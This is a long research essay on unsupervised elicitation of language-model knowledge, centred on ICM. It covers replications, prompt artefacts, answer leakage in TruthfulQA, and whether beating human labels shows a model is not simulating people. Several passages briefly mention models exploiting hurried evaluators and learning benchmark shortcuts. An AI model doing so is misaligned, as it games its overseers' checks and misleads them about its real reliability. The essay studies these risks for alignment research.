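The reference answers to moral questions are almost necessarily human judgments. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran ICM on three sets of moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. The four open models they tested were Mistral-7B, OLMo2-13B and the two Llama models that Wen and colleagues used.

The first set was 2,024 items that Alizadeh and colleagues sampled from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on everyday behaviour. A typical claim is that it's polite to quit a job with no notice. Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of what participants think, without endorsing their views.

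For all four models, ICM's labels agreed with the crowd at least 81% of the time. With zero-shot prompting, the smaller Llama base model was barely better than guessing and the larger one reached about 75%. ICM's labels also beat the chat versions of the models, even when the chat models had many human-labelled examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels did slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for all the models except the smaller Llama.

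However, in each comparison, Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned base models on ICM's labels but chat models on the human labels. Chat models have already had a lot of additional training, which might make them easier or harder to teach, so we can't attribute the difference in scores to the labels alone. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem on the benchmarks by fine-tuning the same base model on both sets of labels.

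The second set was ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios written by crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Several people checked each scenario, and the builders discarded those the checkers disagreed on. Alizadeh and colleagues took 1,024 items from each of four parts, covering commonsense morality, duties, justice and utilitarian judgments. Training on human labels did better than ICM's raw labels, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most of the tasks.

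The results varied a lot between the four parts. On commonsense morality, where an item might ask whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, ICM raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 67% to 96% and that of the smaller Llama from 65% to 86%. Gains were smaller on the utilitarian items, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, such as an afternoon of hide and seek in which a younger brother giggled throughout or one in which he got tired enough to nap without whining. There, Mistral rose from 49% to 60%, the smaller Llama from 52% to 60%, and the larger Llama from 76% to 82%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of weighing up consequences.

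The third test measured whether the models affirm human rights equally for different groups of people. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups to make 8,094 claims, such as that poor people have the right to own property. The base models made errors on an average of 11.97% of the claims and the chat models on 9.85%. ICM made errors on 4.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't compare ICM with training on human labels on this test.

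An error on this test isn't always a factual mistake. Some statements describe a rights violation, such as members of a group being arbitrarily arrested, detained or exiled. Alizadeh and colleagues mark these as reversed, so the expected answer is presumably "false". But the groups include refugees, homeless people and people from North Korea, and for some of them "true" would be reasonably accurate. All the models made fewer errors when the statements described what should be the case instead of what is. ICM's low error rate may therefore come from treating the groups more uniformly, as one would expect from a method that favours labels that are consistent with each other.

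In the conference version of the paper, Alizadeh and colleagues write that ICM sometimes still falls short of fine-tuning on human labels, and that people remain essential for checking a model after training.

### Other comparisons

Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to predict survey answers for different countries and political parties, and also tested it on two tasks that involve chatbot responses. In the first, the model chose which of two responses a certain kind of user would prefer, such as someone who wants short, direct facts. It was right 78.7% of the time with ICM's labels as examples in the prompt, and 79.2% of the time with gold labels.

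The second task was to write answers to contested political questions that represented the views of Democrats, Republicans or independents. Another language model scored each answer out of five for how well it did this. Answers written with the help of ICM's labels averaged 4.29, and those written with gold labels averaged 4.44. Gold labels on these tasks record what the group prefers, so a perfect score would mean predicting those preferences perfectly.

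Those figures come from the larger Llama model, which did unusually well. Mahbub and colleagues repeated the work with six models on all four of their datasets, and ICM beat gold labels in eight of the 24 combinations. On the survey questions from many countries, only the larger Llama fully matched gold labels, and the other models got roughly half to two-thirds of the improvement that gold labels gave. OLMo-3-7B, the weakest of the six, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets.

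A few human labels could also make a large difference where ICM did badly. For the countries with the lowest scores, Mahbub and colleagues supplied the real human answers to four of the questions on which ICM was least confident, then reran ICM with those answers fixed. For Nigeria, accuracy on new questions rose by about 33 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. If the base model knows little about a group, a few human answers can help more than further searching for coherent labels.

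Methods other than coherence can also train models without annotators. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used no human annotation and no checks of final answers to train reward models that judge each step of reasoning. These models did about as well as supervised ones at picking the best of several solutions, and they gave a more robust training signal for reinforcement learning than a reward model trained on gold labels.

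Results on video are more mixed. *IsoVRBench* (2026) compares two reward models for generated videos, both of the same design and size. VideoReward learned from human preferences, while the other model learned from pairs of videos whose labels came from controlled changes. The model trained without human labels scored higher on one benchmark, 60.1 to 56.3, but lower on three others, by 1.7 to 5.2 points.

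The benchmark that the label-free model won includes videos from two generators that VideoReward had not seen in training. VideoReward scored those two generators lower than people did, and the two it had trained on higher. It seems to have learned partly to recognise which generator made a video. This shortcut works well on tests built from human preferences, where knowing which two generators are being compared is enough to predict between 74.1% and 78.2% of the labels. A label-free model can beat a human-trained one on videos from unfamiliar generators because it never learned this shortcut, even if it has learned nothing about video quality beyond what people know.

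## What produces these gains, and do they replicate?

ICM puts examples in the prompt, reuses the model's own earlier answers, removes contradictions and searches for labels that predict one another. Wen and colleagues credited this search with most of the improvement. If the parts that need less compute are enough to produce the gains, the gains may mainly reflect how badly zero-shot prompting works on a base model.

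In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on the same benchmarks and Llama base models. They built simple methods from every part of ICM except the explicit search for mutual predictability, and compared them with gold labels.

### Random labels

The simplest method used random labels. Shrivastava and colleagues took a few training examples, labelled half of them true and half false, and put them before each test question. On the three main benchmarks, two such examples closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many gold-labelled examples.

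Random labels can help because a base model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing. Even a wrongly labelled example shows that the text is a list of claims, each ending in "True" or "False". On Alpaca, the score with one randomly labelled example was within a point of the score with gold-labelled examples. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four random examples raised the zero-shot score by about 10 and 13 points, respectively.

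On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels peaked at about 61%, but accuracy with gold labels kept rising, to about 68% with sixteen examples. On the gender task, random labels did significantly worse than no examples.

### Two rounds of self-labelling

To do better than random labels, Shrivastava and colleagues had the model supply the labels, a procedure they call bootstrapping. They first collected zero-shot predictions on a random batch of training examples. They put eight of those examples, half marked true and half false, before each example in a new batch and recorded the model's answers. Those answers became the labels in a 128-example prompt. More rounds or longer prompts added one or two points at most.

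They also removed contradictions after each round. For a pair of opposite Alpaca claims, they marked the one the model scored higher as true and the other as false. For each GSM8K problem, they took the highest-scoring solution. If the model leaned towards "True" for it, they marked that solution and all others with the same final answer as true, and the rest as false.

This GSM8K rule might help because it favours the most common answer, which is often right, and not because it checks arithmetic. If most candidate solutions reach the same number, that number has more chances to get the top score. The AI agents in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study found the same shortcut, picking the most common answer, on a different set of maths problems.

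Shrivastava and colleagues also tested the methods by fine-tuning. They labelled 512 examples, trained the model on them, and used the updated model to label the next 512, continuing this way through the training set three times. The table gives the share of the gap to gold labels that each method closed, as a range across the benchmarks.

| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
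|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The fine-tuned model in the first row trained on the answers that a model gave after seeing a few randomly labelled examples, not on random labels.

Even without bootstrapping, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with the contradictions removed nearly matched gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, though not on TruthfulQA. Labelling order seemed to matter less than removing contradictions. Shrivastava and colleagues had suspected that ICM benefits from labelling easy examples first, so they tried keeping only the model's most confident predictions from each batch. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after more rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

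The simple methods are also much faster. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256 on the same dataset.

### Does mutual predictability matter?

Fabien Roger, who co-authored both the ICM paper and the follow-up, was at first impressed by mutual predictability. In the forum thread on Wen and colleagues' work, he described trying the idea on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. He searched for a set of labels consistent enough that a probe trained on some of the examples could predict the labels of the others. On standard datasets of true and false statements, this did about as well as training on the correct labels. It failed on one dataset, of news topics, and he thought an odd prompt format might be the cause.

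Roger and his co-authors later found that Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) did roughly as well. This 2022 method searches inside a model for a direction that confidently assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, and it has no term for mutual predictability. They concluded that both methods look for a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin, and that this is enough on easy datasets. Roger added to the thread that he was now "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

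Wen and colleagues had reached the opposite view, that mutual predictability is the main cause of ICM's success. They removed the consistency rule and kept mutual predictability. On TruthfulQA the results were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label. They write that removing the rule often leaves the best achievable performance unchanged but makes the results vary more.

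Judging the method by its best run is generous, though, because a developer without labels has to choose between runs by their scores, and a set of identical labels can score very well on mutual predictability. On Alpaca, the method seems to need the rule.

The follow-up shows that on these benchmarks ICM's compute-intensive search adds little to two rounds of self-labelling, but coherence may still matter. Bootstrapping picks each new label by conditioning on earlier ones, which tends to make the labels more mutually predictable, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out. Qiu and colleagues treat ICM and bootstrapping as special cases of a single objective, which is to find the behaviour that is most compressible and jointly predictable. If they are right, that would explain why the two methods get nearly the same results.

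### Equally accurate labels

Wen and colleagues ran a test that gives better evidence for coherence. They wanted to rule out the possibility that Llama models tolerate wrong labels on these benchmarks, so that any fairly accurate set would do as well as gold labels. They made a second set of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with errors placed at random, and used each set as examples in a long prompt. ICM's labels always did substantially better.

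Mahbub and colleagues repeated the test on their opinion and preference datasets. They shuffled the errors in ICM's labels while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point, and averaged over five shuffles. ICM's labels did better than the shuffled ones on all four datasets, by about eight points on each of the two survey datasets and by less on the other two. On the survey questions from many countries, the shuffled labels were no better than no examples.

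This is a little surprising, because a learner can often ignore random errors, which no rule explains, but can easily learn errors that follow a pattern. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they fit the model's own understanding of the task. This could happen if ICM's mistakes fall mostly on hard examples. Random corruption also flips the labels of easy ones, so the prompt might include an obviously wrong sum marked true, and the model may then doubt its understanding of what the labels mean.

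The number of examples may explain why random labels worked so well in the follow-up and so badly here. Shrivastava and colleagues reported results for random labels with just two examples, which can show the format while giving little evidence about the labels. A prompt with a hundred or more examples gives the model enough evidence to detect that the labels don't fit.

The equal-accuracy test is good evidence that ICM finds labels the model can easily learn from, but weaker evidence about what those labels represent. In Mahbub and colleagues' version of the test, the right answers were the majority opinions of countries and political parties, and coherent labels had the same advantage.

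### Ten times as much data

Shrivastava and colleagues used the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets, about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000. Fine-tuning on gold labels gained about ten points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to around 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

The collapse probably happened because the model produced new labels between training steps and could train on its own mistakes. Labelling everything once at the start avoided the collapse. But for the method that only removes contradictions from zero-shot predictions, fixed labels did significantly worse than repeated relabelling on small training sets. For the other methods, the extra data still didn't improve results when the labels were fixed.

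Shrivastava and colleagues explain the difference as one between eliciting an ability and teaching one. A base model that can already check much of school arithmetic mainly needs to learn what the task is. A couple of thousand labels can be enough for that, even if some are wrong, which is why the model's own labels work nearly as well as gold ones. After that, more labels help only if they correct the model's mistakes. For example, if the model accepts solutions that confuse a 20% discount with paying 20% of the price, thousands of gold labels can teach it the difference, but its own labels would repeat the mistake.

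This changes what it means for ICM to match gold labels. Training on 2,000 gold labels shows roughly what the base model can already do, and Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that getting close to this is "not a very high bar". On GSM8K and Alpaca, training on the full set of gold labels could produce a better model. ICM itself might do better than the simple methods with 30,000 examples, but testing this would be very expensive.

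The elicitation explanation also fits the reward-model experiments, in which Claude 4 Sonnet learned more from 5,000 human labels than from ICM's.

### Running ICM again

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried and failed to reproduce ICM using Wen and colleagues' published code. They aimed to label 256 examples each from Alpaca and the gender task. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. That is far below the roughly 80% that Wen and colleagues reported, although their figure is for predictions on new examples, not for the labels themselves.

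They checked with Wen and colleagues that they were using the same settings, and other researchers told them about similar problems. Stopping the Alpaca search at its peak would have given a respectable result, but someone without gold labels would not know when to stop.

An accuracy of 46% on at most 256 examples is not clearly different from guessing. On Alpaca, giving every claim the same label would score near 50%, and Wen and colleagues saw this happen when they removed the consistency rule. A weak repair step might therefore have caused the collapse, though Shrivastava and colleagues don't identify a cause. The slow decline on the gender task looks like a different problem.

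Despite these failures, the co-author replicated the original results on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The replication used separate code, so an error in one codebase is a less likely explanation for those results, but outsiders can't run the experiment because the model is private.

Two other groups have used ICM on open models and obtained good results. Mahbub and colleagues, who include Shi Feng, an author of the ICM paper, used Wen and colleagues' usual settings. Each search took four to six hours, and they kept the highest-scoring of several, which may have protected them from runs that went wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues, who share no author with the ICM paper, got strong results on moral judgments.

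So the method seems to work outside the original team, but both groups tested it on different data and did not rerun the benchmarks behind Wen and colleagues' headline comparisons. For Alpaca and the gender task, the two comparisons with individual human annotators, the attempt from outside the original experiments failed.

### A space at the end of the prompt

Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts in the published code ended with a space. Llama reads text in chunks called tokens, and most of its tokens for words already include the space in front of them. A prompt that ends in a space is unusual, and in the training text a number often comes next. The model continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when a space was added at the end, it continued with "1300KM from Spain".

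Removing the space from the prompt improved zero-shot accuracy slightly, and accuracy with randomly labelled examples more. The base models were therefore somewhat better than Wen and colleagues' baselines suggested, and some of ICM's apparent gain came from correcting for a bad prompt.

The space may have lowered ICM's scores too. Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't get ICM to run properly, so they took its scores from the original paper, while their own methods used the better prompt. This makes the comparison a little unfair to ICM, so the finding that simple methods come close to gold labels is better supported than any ranking of those methods against ICM.

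The gender task shows how much the baseline matters. The gap between zero-shot prompting and gold labels is 15 points in Wen and colleagues' figures but only three in Shrivastava and colleagues', where one round of bootstrapping was enough to match gold labels. With a three-point gap, a one-point measurement error changes the share of the gap that a method appears to close by about 33 percentage points.

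### The TruthfulQA answer key

The TruthfulQA result has a more specific problem, because the consistency rule in those experiments came from the gold labels.

Without any rule, a question with seven answers, three true and four false, has $2^7 = 128$ possible labellings. This rule leaves only two, the correct labelling and its exact opposite, so the model needs to label only one answer correctly to get the rest right.

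For the question of which is the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, the model can easily reject London, Rome and Moscow because they are capitals. Saint Petersburg is much harder to reject because it is very large and isn't a capital. Its reference answer is presumably "false" only because Istanbul, which is partly in Europe, is larger. A model judging Saint Petersburg alone might well accept it, but under the rule, a model that rejects London must also reject Saint Petersburg.

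Shrivastava and colleagues describe a second way the information could leak. Labelling all four answers true would mean that four different cities are each the biggest, and a base model would probably predict that set of labels poorly. Mutual predictability would then favour labelling all four false, even if the model had no information about any of the cities.

The simple rule that Wen and colleagues describe, that two different answers can't both be true, would not have worked well on TruthfulQA anyway. The benchmark lists several correct answers to each question, and many are paraphrases of one another.

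Most of the improvement over zero-shot prompting probably doesn't depend on the leak. Wen and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse when they dropped the rule altogether, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that plain bootstrapping, which doesn't use the rule, moved closer to gold labels with each round. But the last few points, which separate "close to gold" from "matches gold", might depend on the leak.

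The leak also affects Wen and colleagues' test of bad starting labels. Starting from random labels worked about as well on average as starting from correct ones, and even entirely wrong labels did limited damage. But they ran this test on TruthfulQA, where correcting one answer can correct every other answer to the same question. Recovery could be harder on a benchmark whose answers constrain each other less.

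### Guessing the answers without the questions

TruthfulQA has weaknesses that predate ICM. Alex Turner showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Only one option can be right, so two options that mean the same thing must both be wrong. The option that differs from all the others is often right.

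The benchmark's creators replied in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that they had written many of the answers as paraphrases to help grade free-form responses, not as test options. They released a new version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, and found that models' scores on the two versions were highly correlated. They also pointed out that nearly all models did better on the new version, which suggested that the extra options had not been giving the answer away. This argument is weak, because guessing gets 50% with two options and only about 20% with five.

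Wen and colleagues' models judged one claim at a time, so they could not compare options in the same way. During the ICM search, though, the prompt contains other claims about the same question, and the search is designed to pick related claims together. This could let a model detect that several answers are versions of the same mistake. That might improve the labels on the training examples, but it would not help on the test, where each claim appears alone.

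The wording of a single answer can also reveal whether it is correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer in the new version, such as its length, the number of negations and how often it hedges. The classifier never saw the question and had no knowledge of the subject, but it was right 68.9% of the time. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%.

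TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so the correct answer is often that something does not happen, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. A model that learned "claims containing 'not' tend to be true" would do well on TruthfulQA and badly almost anywhere else. Gold labels could teach it this pattern, and so could ICM's labels, since a pattern that runs through many examples makes their labels easier to predict from one another. Namjoo and colleagues also released a subset of 476 questions from which they had removed most of these clues, which would make a cleaner test.

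### Could the models have seen the answers before?

Llama's training data may also have included the benchmarks. TruthfulQA, for example, has been public since 2021. If Llama memorised some of the reference answers, ICM might only be helping it recall them, which would be of little use on questions nobody has answered yet.

Wen and colleagues had no access to the models' training text, so they could not check directly whether the benchmarks had leaked into it. They offer some indirect evidence against leakage. The base models' zero-shot scores were low, and the team had turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false claims, which differ from the published format. Earlier research had also found that some of Alibaba's Qwen models improve on benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, a sign of leaked data, while Llama models don't.

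The first of these arguments is the least convincing. Shrivastava and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K and TruthfulQA by ten points or more with a few randomly labelled examples, which can't have taught the model any answers. Llama's zero-shot scores evidently understated its knowledge, so a low score doesn't rule out memorisation. The random-reward evidence is better, but it concerns Llama models in general, not these particular answers.

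A harder test would use data built to resist memorisation and shortcuts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built such datasets for chat preferences, maths and code in their weak-to-strong study. One of the baselines they tuned was label-free elicitation starting from the model's zero-shot predictions, a simpler relative of ICM. Most of the baselines closed only about a fifth of the gap to gold labels, far less than the 83–100% that simple methods closed on the older benchmarks. However, the strong model had just four billion parameters, and ICM might have done better.

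Shrivastava and colleagues likewise say they obtained their results under idealised conditions. The training sets had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, every example had an objective answer, and no other feature of the data was more prominent than the truth. Their follow-up paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), drops these conditions and finds that performance can fall sharply.

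## Does beating human labels show that a model is not simulating humans?

Even if every one of these results had replicated exactly, it would take a further argument to conclude that the models aren't simulating humans. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model that simulates humans reproduces their mistakes.
2. So it can't be more accurate than the humans it simulates.
3. Models trained with ICM were more accurate than human annotators, or than models trained on annotators' labels.
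4. So these models aren't simulating humans.

The conclusion follows only if "humans" means the same people in every line of the argument and "accurate" means agreeing with the facts. Premise 2 is true of a model that copies one person exactly but can be false of a model that predicts what most people would say. On Alpaca, premise 3 is true only in the sense that the ICM-trained model agreed more often with a vote of four people.

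### Which humans?

"Simulating humans" could mean at least three things. A model might predict the particular annotators who labelled a dataset, including the mistakes they made through haste or by misreading the instructions. It might predict the answer most people would give. Or it might predict human-written text, and answer as documents on the subject usually do.

If most people believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, a typical annotator would label that claim "true", though one who studied biology might label it "false". Much of the writing that mentions the claim debunks it, so a model that predicts text might also give the correct answer, "false".

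ICM removes human annotators, which helps because a model can't learn the habits of people whose labels it never sees. In the 2024 experiment on RLHF, evaluators under time pressure accepted many wrong answers, a weakness that a model trained without evaluators can't exploit. But ICM doesn't remove what the base model learned earlier from text in which people give their opinions. When Mahbub and colleagues named a country in the prompt, ICM's labels were about as useful as real survey data for predicting that country's survey answers, so the model was simulating people even without human labels.

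The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe most resembles a predictor of the typical human verdict. Its answers don't depend on who labeled the data.

In their account, mistakes in the labels push training towards the simulator. ICM replaces human labels with the base model's own, but the same pressure can remain. If the base model repeats a common misconception on 1% of the examples, fine-tuning on its labels again penalises correct answers to those questions. Whether ICM reduces this pressure therefore depends on how many common mistakes get into the labels.

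### How a simulator can beat the people it simulates

People make some mistakes at random and others because they share a false belief. A model that predicts the typical verdict avoids the random mistakes, which is enough to make premise 2 false.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each annotator gives the typical verdict 70% of the time, independently of the others. A model that predicts the typical verdict perfectly agrees with any one annotator 70% of the time. Now suppose the reference answer is the majority vote of five annotators. The vote matches the typical verdict when three, four or five of them give it:

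$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

The model agrees with the vote 83.7% of the time. A sixth annotator agrees with the vote when both give the typical verdict or both depart from it, which happens 0.7 × 0.837 + 0.3 × 0.163 = 63.5% of the time. The model beats the annotator by 20 points just by predicting what people usually say.

A model that simulates human judgment can outperform individual human labels even when the reference answers are facts. Suppose the typical verdict is wrong on 30% of the questions, and each annotator gives the typical verdict 70% of the time. The simulator scores 70%, but an individual annotator scores only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. A perfect predictor of the typical verdict will beat the individuals as long as that verdict is right more than half the time. It does worse than they do only on the questions where most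 people are wrong, because it misses all of these and an annotator still gets 30% of them right.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) deliberately built a simulator like this, prompting OpenAI's models to stand in for crowd workers choosing between responses to Alpaca instructions, so that others could test training methods cheaply. A single person agreed with the majority vote of three others 66% of the time, and the best single prompt for GPT-4 agreed with that majority 68% of the time. A simpler GPT-4 annotator also varied much less than people did, scoring 0.1 on a measure of variability compared with 0.35 for people. To make the simulated crowd realistic, the researchers used 13 different annotators and reversed a quarter of their answers at random.

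The figures are close to the 65.5% and 68.0% that Wen and colleagues report for models trained on human labels and on ICM's labels, respectively. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the two tests differ. But the figures show that a system built only to imitate human preferences can outperform a single person by this much.

How well a perfect simulator could do on such data depends on how disagreement is spread across the comparisons. If people find every comparison equally hard, an agreement rate of 66% with a vote of three implies that each person gives the typical verdict about 74% of the time, and a perfect predictor of that verdict would score about 83%. At the other extreme, everyone might agree on about a third of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest, in which case nothing could beat 66%. Real preferences presumably fall somewhere in between, so a score of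 68% is unremarkable for a simulator unless they are very near the second extreme.

Chess gives a cleaner demonstration because wins and losses don't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models to predict the next move in games by human players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned from the moves and results alone, with no ratings or scores for individual moves.

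When the first two models almost always played the move they considered most probable, they reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. If each weak player blunders in a different place, the most common move in a position is often a good one. The gain came mostly from large improvements in a few positions. When a model instead picked moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities, it still made some of the blunders, and the paper's theory implies that a model choosing moves this way can't beat its best teacher.

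Similarly, at each step ICM assigns the label that the base model gives the higher probability, even if the margin is small, so random disagreement in the model's training text tends to drop out.

The vote also has limits, since the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the players' moves were too alike. They say their work is evidence of "just denoising of errors", not of solutions that a human expert couldn't find.

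*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine models that predict the moves of players at different levels. Each model plays better than the players it learned from because it works like a vote among them, but it still makes many human-like blunders. In one position, the versions trained on weaker players predict a tempting but wrong pawn move that people stop playing at a rating of around 1500. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen undefended, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time.

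The chess engine Maia is designed to simulate human players, and it plays better than the players it simulates. A language model that simulates humans could likewise outscore them on a benchmark by avoiding individual slips, while still being wrong wherever people are usually wrong.

### What counts as correct

Whether a high score is evidence of more than this depends on the reference answers, which mean something different on each of the four tasks in Wen and colleagues' main experiments.

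| Task | What counts as correct | Can the facts and common opinion differ? | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | The right final answer, with steps that pass a check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rarely, because careful people agree about school arithmetic | The model can check arithmetic, as a simulator of a careful person would |
| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's own list of true and false answers | Yes, because the questions invite misconceptions | The model avoids many misconceptions, as a simulator of well-informed writers would |
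| Alpaca | The majority vote of four people | No, because the vote is the standard | The model predicts what people usually prefer |
| Author's gender | The blogger's self-reported gender | Yes, and readers were right only 60% of the time | The model uses clues that readers miss or misjudge |

Alpaca scores both a truth-tracking model and a simulator on agreement with human preferences. If four people preferred a fluent answer with a mistake in it, a model that noticed the mistake and chose the other answer would lose a point. The score could show that ICM's labels are less noisy than those of single annotators, but no score could show that the model favours the truth over human opinion.

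A high score on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that a model is not simulating humans. Many people believe the benchmark's false answers, but someone had to know the true ones to build it, and they had mostly been written down. A model can therefore do very well by predicting how a careful reference work would answer. This is still human simulation, and the vault example in the first section shows why it could fail later, on a trick that no human understands. The consistency rule also leaked some of the answers in this experiment, which further weakens the evidence.

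The gender task is the best evidence against simulation. Its reference labels are the authors' actual genders, and the model scored about 80% against them. A model that copied the annotators would have scored about 60%.

A simulator of the typical reader could in principle have reached 80% too, because averaging can turn many poor guesses into a good one. If the typical reader's verdict were right 80% of the time and each reader gave that verdict two-thirds of the time, individual readers would be right 60% of the time, as the annotators were. But any two readers would also agree with each other only about 56% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

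Wen and colleagues could check how often annotators agree, because they collected five judgments on every example. Annotators probably agree more than this explanation allows, since they have similar ideas about how men and women write. If they do, their shared mistakes would keep the typical verdict well below 80% accuracy. The explanation looks even less likely on the 48 training examples, where annotators were right 53.8% of the time and would have had to agree barely more often than chance.

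It is harder to rule out that the model is predicting human-written text. The gender data come from *Effects of age and gender on blogging* (Schler, Koppel and colleagues), which analysed tens of thousands of blogs and found significant differences between men's and women's writing in both style and content. Its classifier, which relied partly on ordinary features such as small grammatical words, identified the author's gender correctly about 80% of the time. That test isn't directly comparable with choosing between two posts, but it shows that a simple program could infer gender from text long before large language models existed.

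Training a base model to predict the next word encourages it to pick up the same patterns, because information about the author improves those predictions. The web also contains a great deal of writing by people who mention their gender, so the model may have learned to connect style with gender from millions of examples that in effect included the answer.

This counts against simulation of readers' beliefs, since no ordinary reader would decide which blogger was the man by comparing how often each used small words. Human-written text can contain facts that its readers don't notice, and a model that predicts text well can learn them. But the gender task doesn't show what happens on questions where the text contains no such cues, or where the dominant cues point to a false answer. Readers seem to have had only weak opinions about which blogger was the man, so the model had to do better than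 near-guessing but didn't have to contradict something that almost everyone believes.

### How human preferences shaped the judge

The production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, rather than factual correctness or a human vote, decided the comparison between the two Claude 4 Sonnet assistants. Wen and colleagues don't describe how Anthropic trained that reward model.

If Anthropic trained the judge mostly on human preferences, a high score would mean that an assistant's responses resemble what people have tended to like. If people like confident explanations that happen to be wrong, the judge may score those highly too. Such a judge might even be biased toward the assistant trained on human labels, which would make the tie between the two assistants more impressive for ICM. But the tie would still measure how well ICM recovers human preferences.

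Suppose instead that the judge learned mostly from AI feedback, with a model grading responses by written principles, as in constitutional AI. Its standards would depend less on individual raters, but they would still come from principles people wrote and a model trained on human text. That model would also be a close relative of the Claude 4 Sonnet models being judged, so the judge and the label-free assistant might share mistakes, and each would then look good by the other's standards.

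The label-free assistant did better on chat and safety, where a good response is largely a matter of human judgment, and worse on mathematics and code. This is some further evidence against ICM being especially good at recovering truth, since we might then expect the reverse. But better human labels for mathematics and code could also explain the pattern.

### Comparing the errors

The argument needs evidence about which questions the model gets wrong as well as how many. A human simulator should get the same questions wrong as people do, whereas a truth-tracking model with the same score should make different mistakes.

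Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a test for this while comparing image-recognition networks with people. Suppose a person and a model answer the same questions with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$. If their errors are independent, the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong should be

$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j)$$

Let $c_{obs}$ be the share on which this actually happens. Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

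$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A value of zero means no more overlap than chance would produce, and a positive value means that the two tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Correcting for chance matters because accurate observers often agree even when their errors are unrelated. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the example of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time and therefore match on 90.5% of the questions.

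On the gender task, an annotator gets roughly 40 of every 100 questions wrong and a model gets roughly 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, the annotator will also be wrong on about 40% of the model's 20 errors, or 8 questions. If the model errs only by copying the annotator's errors, the annotator will be wrong on all 20.

| How the model's 20 errors arise | Both wrong | Both right | Error consistency (κ) |
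|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the person's | 8 | 48 | 0 |
| Only on questions where people are guessing | 10 | 50 | 0.09 |
| Only by copying the person's errors | 20 | 60 | 0.55 |

The model's accuracy is 80% in every row. Wen and colleagues report accuracies but no analysis of this kind, so we can't tell from their published results which row is closest to the truth. They already have most of the data they would need for one in the annotators' answers to the gender test. Burns and colleagues made a related comparison of students' and supervisors' errors in their weak-to-strong experiments.

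Some questions are hard for everyone because the evidence is thin or the wording is unclear, and on these the errors of people and models will coincide even if neither has influenced the other. For the middle row, we assume that nobody errs on 20 easy questions, that people guess on the other 80, and that the model makes all its errors among those 80. Half of the model's 20 errors then fall on questions the person also gets wrong.

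If people are never worse than guessing on any question, a person will on average be wrong on at most 10 of the 20 questions the model gets wrong. An overlap well above 10 would mean that some questions systematically mislead people and also mislead the model. With 100 questions, chance alone moves the count by about two in either direction, so 10 shared errors would be almost no evidence either way, but 18 would be hard to explain by guessing.

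Even an overlap of 18 wouldn't prove copying. If a man's blog is entirely about knitting and his style resembles that of most women in the sample, a reader would probably get his gender wrong, and so would a model that weighed the evidence perfectly, because the evidence is misleading. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general point with two sorting programs that use different methods but always give identical output. In their terms, similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies.

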